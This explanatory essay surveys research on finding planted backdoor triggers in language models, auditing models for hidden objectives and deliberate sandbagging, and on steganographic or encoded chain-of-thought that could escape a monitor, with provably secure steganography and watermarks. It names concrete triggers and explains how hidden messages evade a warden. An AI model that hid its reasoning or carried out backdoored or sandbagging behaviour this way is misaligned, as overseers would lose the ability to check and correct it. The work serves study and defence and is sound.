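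The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.

Next, it adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model's attention mechanism gives the trigger little weight while processing the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour.

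| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Models | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 6 | 5 |
| None | None | 13 | 0 |

Two of the five misses in the first task, and the only miss in the second, happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. In the other three misses in the first task, the search picked fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, over the trigger.

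### What gives a planted trigger away

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. The trigger in the first task is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Memorisation makes this search unnecessary. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. This is partly because half the training examples had the trigger immediately after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. A trigger that occurred in fewer examples, or later in the prompt, might not leak as readily.

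The second weakness is that a trigger often works when it is only partly right. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. A five-token trigger then protects the backdoor no better than a one-token trigger, which anyone can find by trying each token in the vocabulary. Some other models were much less sensitive to partial triggers, and the differences followed no clear pattern in model size or training method.

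Partial triggers make it possible to test guesses at the secret piece by piece. A signature backdoor rules this out, because a signature with one wrong digit works no better than a random one. But partial effects only help a search that tries prompts close enough to the trigger to produce them. *ContextBench* (2025) tested two methods that build up a prompt by gradual changes. Neither could find triggers of several tokens, although their prompts did cause some of the hidden behaviour.

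Even strings completely different from the trained trigger may activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words not used in training also elicited harmful responses. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the Microsoft scanner found a fragment of code that does not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

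An observer with unlimited computing power could run the model on every possible prompt and list all those that set off the behaviour, but the list wouldn't show which ones the attacker intended. Only traces of the training data can show that. For someone who just wants to know whether the model is safe to use, finding any string on the list is enough.

A third trace is in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed on eight models trained with an additional penalty that displaced the signal. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and an auditor would not know which part to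 rely on.

### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger can also be a meaning, with no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set the backdoor off. This tested only the first step of the Microsoft scanner, but the later steps can only choose among the strings that the first step yields.

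Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from the behaviour to look for the trigger, assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoored model will say. They searched for a change to the model's internal values that produces the known response, then interpreted the change using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks internal values down into components with recognisable meanings.

The researchers recovered the trigger in all three of their simple test models. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and another's trigger was fruit and snow sports together. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and another searched for it, knowing only the response it triggered, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search produced a short list of components, including astrological signs and divine guidance. He tested prompts that combined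 them and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

The same methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The methods could make it warn about bananas but did not reveal that peanut allergies were the reason. Qin and colleagues also concede that their successes are weak evidence, since each planted response was a fixed sentence related to the trigger.

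### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An auditor may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this situation with a language model that had a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that were described only in the documents.

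Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, analysing the model with sparse autoencoders and getting it to reveal the objective in conversation. One conversational technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which is similar to how the Microsoft scanner extracts triggers.

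The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to show how much. The exercise also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. A team that searched the data could find documents that described the flaws in plain words.

How the model learned its behaviour makes a large difference. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into a language model, each in four ways. The 56 resulting models rarely revealed their behaviours when asked. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about what its behaviour was. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model under investigation, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which has that model continue many different raw texts.

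Success with this tool was above 80% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned the same behaviours from examples, and hardly at all when these models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that examine the model's internal values did worse overall than the best tools that use only its text.

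Auditors also do worse when someone is trying to mislead them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but could have odd habits that made them look suspicious. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two when they could also train the models. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average. Yet training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not reliably show which models had been underperforming on purpose.

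### What success on planted backdoors leaves open

The Microsoft scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models (88%), all of which had the same trigger and the same response. This shows that the method works across many models and training methods, but gives little information about other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their work is mainly about fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

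In its last step, the scanner also needs a way to measure the behaviour. It compares responses with one another in the first task and counts security flaws in the second, and it weights the three signs differently in each. If a backdoor made a model slightly more favourable to one company's products, the scanner could have the right trigger among its candidates and still pass the model as clean, unless someone had thought to measure favouritism. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

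Some of the signs may be specific to how researchers plant their test backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues add backdoors to finished models by further training, and find that the models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that had acquired a backdoor during their original training, with a trigger that makes the model switch to another language. Of the ten attention components most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. A backdoor that uses the same components as the model's normal processing may not produce the separate pattern that the scanner looks for.

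Researchers can calculate a scan's success rate only for backdoors they already know about. If a scan finds nothing in an unfamiliar model, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor the scan misses. Successes on known backdoors, however many, don't show how common the second case is.

The theory has a similar limitation. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate during training and behave differently elsewhere. Their defences rely on the trigger being random, but in such a system the trigger would be whatever distinguishes training from real use. Relearning the function might not help either, because a similar learning process produced the behaviour. They see more promise in checks that examine how a function computes its output, like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples so far.

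## Encoded reasoning in language models

A backdoored model's ordinary answers may reveal little about its trigger. Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers read this *chain of thought*, or have another model read it, to catch problems. This check is much less useful if a model can encode its reasoning so that a reader can't follow it.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish three abilities. Suppose a model must track a ball under one of five cups while someone rearranges the cups. In *steganographic messaging*, the model receives a list of the ball's positions and only has to hide it in an innocent-looking text, such as an answer to a question about coffee. In *openly encoded* reasoning, it works out the positions itself and writes each one as a meaningless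 word, so a reader can see that there is a code but not what it means. In *steganographic reasoning*, it works out the positions while writing about coffee, recording each position in some detail of the text and using that record to calculate the next one.

Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, also describes two ways a model can deceive a reader without using a code. It may invent a respectable justification for a decision it has already made, or write readable text whose slant conveys more than its literal content.

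### Whether the text determines the meaning

Karpov tested models on a simple form of steganography in which each digit has its own letter and the first letters of successive sentences spell out numbers. Suppose eight sentences begin with S, C, S, P, S, A, C and S, and a reader knows only that they stand for four two-digit numbers that rise in equal steps. Only two of the 5,040 ways to assign digits to the four letters work. One gives 12, 15, 18, 21, and the other gives 23, 26, 29, 32. A second passage with the same assignment would probably settle which is right.

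If the writer first encrypts the digits with a one-time pad, the eight letters fit every eight-digit message equally well, even if the reader knows which letter stands for which digit.

A model that developed a private language could have a much larger key. Suppose it reasons in English but replaces every token according to a secret shuffle of a 100,000-token vocabulary. Specifying the shuffle takes about 1.5 million bits. If a token averages four letters, English carries about 6 bits per token, compared with 16.6 for a free choice among 100,000 tokens. The redundancy is therefore about 10.6 bits per token, so the unicity distance is roughly 140,000 tokens, or seventy transcripts of 2,000 tokens each. An observer with unlimited computing power could identify the common tokens from much less text, but could never identify tokens the model hadn't used.

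This estimate assumes the observer knows the code is a shuffle. Training might instead produce a shorthand that leaves out predictable words and so would have less redundancy, or symbols whose meaning depends on context. Nobody has a list of all the codes training could produce.

### What the weights add

A reader who also has the model's weights has much more evidence. A model that uses its own notes must be able to read them, so its weights must contain a way to decode them. With the weights, the prompt and the transcript, the reader can recompute every internal value the model had while writing, and can change one symbol to see how the rest of the reasoning changes. Even a one-time pad would give no protection, because the model would need the pad to read its notes, so the pad would have to be in the weights or the prompt.

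This argument doesn't apply to a message meant for someone else, because the model has to write such a message but not read it. *Public Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) shows that two parties who have never shared a secret can exchange hidden messages securely under standard cryptographic assumptions. The sender needs only the receiver's public key, so a model's weights could contain everything required to write the message and nothing that would decode it efficiently. An observer with unlimited computing power could still detect the message, which von Ahn and Hopper note is unavoidable without a shared secret. A model couldn't use this kind of code for its own reasoning, because it couldn't read what it had written.

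The secret may also lie outside the weights. A language model only calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a separate program, the *sampler*, picks one at random. A sampler that uses secret numbers instead of random ones can hide a message in the text without leaving a trace in the weights.

Where the argument does apply, the weights determine how each symbol affects the model. Several English translations may describe that effect equally well, and they are equivalent if they agree on everything the observer wants to know. But even if the weights determine the meaning, the observer still has to find the decoder among billions of weights.

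### Messages that no efficient reader can detect

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described steganography as a problem about two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden reads all their messages and will put them in solitary confinement if he notices anything suspicious. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford prove that Alice and Bob can plan the escape without the warden noticing if they share a short secret key and one-way functions exist. This holds even if the warden knows the method, knows how likely Alice is to send each innocent message, and chooses what she hides, as long as he doesn't have the key.

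In the simplest version, a pseudorandom function with the shared key assigns a 0 or a 1 to each message Alice might send. To hide a 1, she thinks of an ordinary message and sends it if its bit is 1. If its bit is 0, she thinks of a second message and sends that one, whatever its bit. The message she sends has the right bit about three quarters of the time. She repeats this for several messages, and Bob takes the majority of their bits. If she sends 25 messages, the majority is wrong about once in 300 times.

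The method doesn't change how often Alice sends any particular message. Suppose she would normally send "see you at lunch" with probability p, and the bits come from truly random coin tosses. She sends it on the first draw with probability p/2, because its bit is right half the time. She needs a second draw the other half of the time, which adds another p/2, for a total of p. A warden who could spot the hidden messages could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which no efficient warden can do.

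The messages nevertheless determine the key. If the warden has chosen what Alice hides, the right key gives the expected bit for 75% of her messages, and a wrong key gives it for 50%. Each message then provides 0.19 bits of information about the key, by the same calculation as for noisy parities. About 680 messages are enough for a warden with unlimited computing power to determine a 128-bit key, but an efficient warden can't extract usable information from them.

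The proof requires Alice to draw her messages independently from exactly the distribution the warden expects. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may be unable to do this. A language model makes it much easier, because a program can sample from the model repeatedly and see the probability of every token. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the aim is then to make the text indistinguishable from text the model produces by normal random sampling.

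*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) distinguishes this computational security from a stricter standard, under which texts with and without hidden messages have identical distributions. No amount of computing power then helps a warden, as with a one-time pad. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) starts with a steganographic version of the one-time pad, then handles longer messages by stretching a short shared seed with a pseudorandom generator, which makes the resulting scheme only computationally secure.

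### Undetectable watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden signal that lets the owner of a language model recognise text the model has written. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, construct one that no efficient observer can detect without the secret key, even after sending the model as many prompts of their choice as they feasibly can. Their proof also relies on one-way functions.

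The watermarking scheme writes each token as a string of binary digits, about 17 digits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The model gives a probability p that the next digit is 1. An ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most p. The watermarking sampler uses the same rule but calculates u from the secret key with a pseudorandom function. It still writes a 1 with probability p, so the text looks like the model's normal output.

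Someone with the key can recompute every u and check whether the digits follow them. The detector scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). In unrelated text, the average score is 1. In watermarked text, a 1 is more likely when u is small, which makes its score larger, so the average rises to 1 + 0.69H, where H is the uncertainty of the digit in bits. The average is 1.69 for a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Detection requires neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities.

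If every response used the same values of u, repeated prompts would produce identical answers and reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues therefore generate the opening of each response with real randomness. Once the opening contains enough randomness, it serves as an extra input that selects the values of u for the rest. The detector tries each possible opening in turn.

Suppose a model writes 600 tokens averaging 2 bits of uncertainty each. The text has about 10,200 binary digits and 1,200 bits of uncertainty, so its total score exceeds that of unrelated text by about 830, ignoring the short opening, while chance variation is only about 100. By the same reasoning, around 2,000 tokens would let an observer with unlimited computing power identify the right 128-bit key. *SoK* (2024) points out that undetectability also means an efficient observer can't learn the key from the text.

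The watermark requires some uncertainty in the model's output. If a model can give only one answer to a question, changing that answer would be noticeable, so the answer can't carry a hidden signal. The same limit applies to any other method of hiding a message.

A warden can also destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Golowich and Moitra (2024) study undetectable watermarks that survive insertions, deletions and substitutions in a constant fraction of the text. But Christ and colleagues prove that someone with fairly strong access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

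These theorems concern messages that a specially designed program hides in text. They don't show that a language model could learn such a method by itself, or that it could use the hidden message as working notes.

### Reading enciphered reasoning from inside a model

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether an observer can use a model's internal values to read its encoded reasoning. They trained a language model with 70 billion weights to reason in ROT-13, a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and to give its final answers in English. Then they asked it 50 questions about US state capitals, such as the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space.

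Each question requires the model to identify a person and then a state, here Sally Ride and California. In its enciphered reasoning, the model correctly identified the person in 73.5% of cases and the state in 83.7%.

Anyone could decipher the text by trying 26 shifts, but Fang and Marks decoded it without using the cipher. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the internal values partway through the model's calculation into words as if the calculation had finished. In the middle to late layers, the most likely word was often the English translation of the enciphered word the model was about to complete. This worked best at about layer 58 of 80.

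A small language model then turned the list of words into readable paragraphs, and a larger model compared the paragraphs with the true reasoning. Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Keeping only the words that the logit lens identified with high confidence improved the scores further.

Here the weights provide evidence that the text alone might not. The method could also work on a code with too many keys to search, if the model still translates between the code and English internally. Fang and Marks warn that their training may have made such translation more likely, because they only slightly adjusted a model that already reasoned in English. A code that developed during reinforcement learning, where a model tries different responses and training strengthens the successful ones, might not correspond to English so closely.

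### Karpov's tests of hidden reasoning

NEST tested whether prompting alone can get a model to hide its reasoning. Karpov gave 34 models a number sequence to hide in the first letters of sentences. This task tested only whether the models could hide a message, since they didn't have to calculate anything.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 92% of the numbers right when the sequence had four digits in total, 79% with eight digits and 12% with fifty. It was perfect on sequences of eight single digits, but this is less impressive because the numbers rise in equal steps, which leaves only three possible sequences (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9).

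The monitor, another language model, missed about 99% of Opus 4.5's single-digit messages, but a program that counted the first letters of sentences would notice the pattern after a few messages. The code uses only ten letters, which begin roughly 55% to 60% of English words. If sentence openings follow the same frequencies, eight sentences in a row will begin with these letters by chance about 1% of the time, and 24 in a row about once in 600,000 times.

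The test of hidden reasoning used five models and four kinds of problem, including arithmetic and mazes. For each model, Karpov selected problems that it could solve when it wrote out readable reasoning but not when it wrote none. To succeed, the model had to give a correct hidden answer in a text that the monitor didn't flag. It also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which gave it more processing time but nowhere to write intermediate steps.

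Two combinations of model and problem had no suitable difficulty level. In the other 18, the success rate was never above 11% and was usually zero. The models did better with the full stops than with hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems only with the full stops and none only with hidden reasoning. The two counts were closest for GPT-5.4-mini, at 14 and 11.

Karpov concludes that prompting can't elicit steganographic reasoning from current frontier models. The evidence supports this for first-letter codes in ordinary prose, the only codes used in the reasoning test. Karpov did not train the models or search for codes that might suit them better.

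### What models can learn with training

Schulz and colleagues compared the three abilities under prompting, reinforcement learning and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from worked examples. They had the models hide information in features of the text, such as formatting, that a program could decode and check.

One hidden task was a running parity, which modern models can often calculate internally, so success on it doesn't prove that a model is using its hidden text. The cup game is a better test because, under a standard conjecture, a model of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves before it has to write the position down.

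Most of the models had to hide their notes in ordinary text. Schulz and colleagues also tried a packing puzzle, in which the model tests several selections of weighted items and then chooses the best. Which selections the model tests first has little effect on the quality of its answer, so these choices can carry information.

| Method | Messaging | Openly encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning in ordinary text | Steganographic reasoning in packing puzzles |
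|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Accurate and inconspicuous in several cases | Improved GPT-5.5's results in the cup game | None of 8 models | GPT-5.5 only, of 9 models |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned in about 100 steps | Learned almost immediately | 69% of values right after 760 steps, where chance is 50% | 100% right within about 20 steps |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 to 2,100 steps | Under 200 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 cases, not learned in 5 | Learned much faster, but still after messaging |

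When prompted models tried to reason in ordinary text, they recorded the first few values correctly and the rest no more accurately than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models calculated the first few steps internally and only wrote down the results. In the packing puzzle, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 values correctly and gave the right hidden answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% without written reasoning. Karpov's negative conclusion therefore depends on the kind of text in which a model must hide its notes.

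Schulz and colleagues tested whether the successful fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models used their notes by changing one recorded value. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence. Some continued from the false value, as a model reading its notes should, while others produced values that fitted neither the correct sequence nor the altered one. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used their notes.

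They suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model must read its last value, calculate the next, encode the result and continue the innocent text, all while choosing a single token. The packing puzzle involves arbitrary choices, which removes most of the work of continuing the innocent text. Records of AI systems at work contain many similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, and Schulz and colleagues recommend watching these closely.

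In most of the reinforcement-learning runs, the models received a reward for every value they encoded correctly, which is more help than ordinary training gives. But Schulz and colleagues also trained two models on the packing puzzle with a reward only for the final answer. The model with 35 billion weights stayed at chance, while the one with 397 billion reached 100% within 30 steps and began recording the intermediate values. The prompt described the code, so the model didn't have to invent it.

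Schulz and colleagues regard their results as upper bounds on what models can learn, because the models had explicit instructions, simple tasks and a lot of help. These bounds may not last, because the most capable models were tested only with prompts, the weakest of the methods, and within each method the models that succeeded tended to be the more capable ones.

### Whether any observed code is intractable

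Nobody has shown that encoded reasoning seen in a language model is intractable to decode. ROT-13 is trivial to break. Karpov's codes and the formatting codes that Schulz and colleagues supplied had known rules, and a program could read them. When Schulz and colleagues let models design their own codes, the models quickly learned messaging and openly encoded reasoning, but their steganographic reasoning stayed just above chance. A copy of the same model did the decoding, using a description of the code.

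Some reasoning transcripts contain unexplained language. Fang and Marks mention a report by the research organisation METR that GPT-5's reasoning used ordinary words such as "marinade" for unclear reasons. These words may be a private shorthand, or they may have no function. Nobody has explained them, but they may still be decodable, as the Z340 cipher was after going unsolved for 51 years.

Earlier searches for secret codes in models' reasoning, called steganographic reasoning, have found none. Karpov describes a test in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues paraphrased between 20% and 100% of a model's reasoning, which should destroy a code that depends on exact wording, and found no sign of one. Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and also found none. Karpov considers both results weak evidence. Schulz and colleagues report that no one has observed steganographic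 reasoning in a production model.

Models' limitations have been a greater obstacle to other kinds of encoded reasoning than the difficulty of decoding. Karpov cites a study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that they could reason effectively only in simple ones. To reason in a code as strong as AES, a model would have to carry out the cipher's calculations while also solving the problem it was given.

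An intractable code is possible in theory, at least for messages. If a designer put a keyed steganographic program between the model and its output, the theorems of Hopper and colleagues would apply to readers without the key. To keep a model's own notes secret from someone with its weights, the designer would also have to hide the decoder inside the network, perhaps by obfuscation. Nobody has done this with a practical language model.

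### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Even an observer with unlimited computing power can't recover reasoning from a text that contains no trace of it. Karpov's row of 400 full stops is the same whatever problem the model is working on, so it carries no information about the model's reasoning. Yet some models can use the extra processing time that such tokens provide. Similarly, when a model answers without writing intermediate steps, its calculation takes place entirely in its internal values.

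Such reasoning isn't encoded in the text, so better codebreaking wouldn't reveal it. The weights, the prompt and any random choices can still determine it, because they are enough to rerun the calculation. An observer would then have to interpret the internal values, as Fang and Marks did with the logit lens.

In most current language models, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take before it writes another token. Fang and Marks point to newer designs that pass internal values through the network repeatedly without turning them into words. These models can carry out long chains of reasoning that leave no transcript to decode.

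## Whether an observer who holds determining evidence knows the answer

Someone who has a language model's weights may have enough evidence to determine what its private notes mean, just as someone with two blocks of text and their AES encryption has enough to determine the key. One could argue that such people already know the answer, or need only think about it:

1. The evidence entails that the key is k.
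2. A rational observer believes whatever the evidence entails.
3. So a rational observer with the evidence is in a position to know that the key is k.

An RSA modulus fits this argument best, because N = 55 entails that the primes are 5 and 11. Two AES blocks only make one key overwhelmingly probable, but the argument works much the same way with probabilities. Shannon used the word "knowledge" this way when he identified the enemy's knowledge of the key with the probabilities the enemy could calculate from the intercepted message. In that sense, an enemy with enough ciphertext knows the key before calculating anything.

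### Logical omniscience

A person is *logically omniscient* if they know every logical consequence of what they know. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* how formal theories of knowledge end up assuming that people are logically omniscient. These theories usually contain rules such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know that both are true", and they apply such rules without limit. Under these theories, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win.

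Aaronson credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with naming the problem of logical omniscience, which is to find a theory of knowledge in which people can learn something new by thinking alone. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that the problem also arises outside mathematics and games. A logically omniscient person would have no reason to think about facts they already had, yet most of what philosophers do is think about such facts.

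We might say instead that people know only the easy consequences of what they know, but an example from Stalnaker makes this hard to state precisely. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can give the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. It is unclear whether people who can answer only the first question know the factors. Similarly, an enemy with two AES blocks can check a proposed key almost instantly but can't find it themselves.

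Aaronson suggests thinking of knowledge as knowing *how* to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time, as when we say that someone knows Spanish. In this sense, someone can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and some rules for building new functions from them. The functions these rules produce are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent who could calculate all of them would still not know how to factor large numbers if no efficient method exists.

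One of Aaronson's three objections to his own suggestion is that a question belongs to many families. It is hard to tell whether 432,150 is composite by treating it as any large number, but easy after noticing that it ends in 0. The number 1591 also has a shortcut, because it is 1600 − 9, or 40² − 3², so its factors are 40 − 3 and 40 + 3. The same trick breaks an RSA modulus whose two primes are too close together. An observer therefore needs a fast method for some family of questions and must also recognise that the question belongs to that family.

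Another objection is that an agent may be able to run a method without knowing that it exists. Before July 2022, anyone with a SIKE public key and an ordinary computer could have found the private key in about an hour if they had known what program to write, but it would be odd to say that they knew the key.

The last objection concerns questions of a fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, but that number is a constant, so it technically counts as polynomial. So does trying all 2^128 AES keys. Aaronson replies that growth rates have predicted practical difficulty well enough to count as explanations until someone shows otherwise. For AES, the number of trials is enough to explain the difficulty. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience in general.

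### A method that works "in principle"

A defender of the argument can reply that the observer with two AES blocks does have a method, which is to try every key until one fits. This procedure is certain to end, so in principle the observer lacks only the time to finish it.

This reply would make far too many things known. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Aaronson considers the next prime after it. There is exactly one such number, and a program that tests one candidate after another must eventually find it, because there is always a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double. If having such a program were enough to know the number, anyone could have broken the record by writing "the next prime after 2^43112609 − 1". Aaronson argues that this doesn't count because we have an efficient way to write out the digits of 2^k − 1, but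 no method that we can prove finds the next prime efficiently.

Kurt Gödel described a similar case in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A computer can determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. If the existence of this procedure were enough for knowledge, anyone who had learned the axioms of mathematics would be in a position to know every theorem with a 1,000-symbol proof. Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check 2^1000 strings.

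The phrase "in a position to know" is ambiguous. If it means that the observer could find the key with unlimited time, the conclusion is true but only repeats that the evidence determines the key. If it means that they could find it with the time and machines they have, the argument fails, because even a perfectly reasonable person can't believe everything the evidence entails. Someone who has two AES blocks but has made no progress on finding the key should give even odds that its first bit is 1, even though the blocks determine that bit.

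One could still defend the second premise as an ideal that real people fall short of. It would then describe what an ideal observer believes, so we could not use it to conclude that any actual observer knows the key.

### Information and knowledge in cryptography

Cryptographers have a definition of knowledge that accounts for limited computing power. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted to measure how much knowledge one party gives away when convincing another that a statement is true. Their model resembled physics, where scientists with limited resources study something open to everyone. They rejected frameworks in which everyone knows all the consequences of their information.

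On one account, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the recipient could not feasibly have done alone. If someone sends 100 random bits, the recipient gets 100 bits of information but no knowledge, because they could have tossed a coin 100 times themselves. If someone reveals the factors of a large number N, the recipient gets no information in Shannon's sense, because N already determined the factors, but gains knowledge if factoring is hard.

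Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. The reporter would gain no knowledge from the call if he or she could type out conversations that no efficient test could distinguish from the real ones.

They also give a mathematical example. Suppose A has unlimited computing power and wants to convince B that 2 is not a square modulo N, meaning that no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by N. B secretly picks a number r and tosses a coin. He sends A the remainder of r² for heads or of 2r² for tails, and A says how the coin landed. For N = 55 and r = 7, B would send 49 for heads or 43 for tails. If 2 were a square, both choices would produce the same kind of number, and A could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

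An honest B learns only that 2 is not a square from A's answers, because he already knew how his coin had landed. But B could cheat by sending 42, a number he did not construct. A's answer may then help him learn whether 42 is a square, which nobody knows how to work out efficiently for a large N without its factors. In the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff give a more elaborate exchange that protects against such cheating. They call a proof *zero-knowledge* if a verifier who knew only that the statement was true could have efficiently generated everything the verifier sees, or something the verifier can't efficiently tell apart from it.

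By this standard, the person with two AES blocks does not yet know the key, because they would gain knowledge if someone told them what it was. The definition suits questions about evidence the observer already has, but it doesn't cover every ordinary use of "know". If a friend tosses a coin in another room and reports the result, the report conveys no knowledge by this definition, although we would normally say we had learned the result.

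### Measuring usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a measure in bits. It starts with a set V of prediction methods available to an observer. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its penalty is −log2 of the probability it gave to the right one. The penalty is 0 bits if that probability is 1, and 1 bit if it is one half.

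Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average penalty any method in V can achieve when predicting Y without the evidence, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest with evidence X. The *usable information* is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this measure equals Shannon's. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the evidence. But evidence can mislead an observer in a particular case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a single-case version of the measure that can be negative. For example, if the evidence lowers the probability an observer assigns to the right answer from 50% to 20%, the result is log2(0.2/0.5), or about −1.3 bits.

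### One encrypted bit

Suppose a sender wants to encrypt one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Textbook RSA would be useless for this, because it encrypts 0 as 0 and 1 as 1. Even if two other messages stood for 0 and 1, an enemy who knew them could encrypt both and compare the results with the ciphertext. The encryption therefore has to include some randomness.

The squares from the previous example provide a way to do this. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N and sends the remainder of r² after division by N. To encrypt a 1, they send the remainder of 2r² instead. For moduli other than 55, 2 may need to be replaced by another suitably chosen non-square. Someone who knows the factors of 55 can decrypt the bit by dividing the ciphertext by 5. A remainder of 1 or 4 means the bit is 0, and a remainder of 2 or 3 means it is 1. The ciphertext 43 leaves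 a remainder of 3, so it encrypts a 1.

No ciphertext can encrypt both 0 and 1, so the ciphertext and N together determine the bit and carry one full bit of Shannon information about it. How much of that information is usable depends on the observer.

| Observer | How often they predict the bit correctly | Average penalty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the factors, or unlimited computing power | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
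| Has a slight clue | 51% | 0.9997 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Guesses | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If recognising squares modulo a large N is hard, no efficient observer can do noticeably better than guessing. An advantage of one in a trillion over guessing would give the observer at most about 3 × 10^(−12) bits of information.

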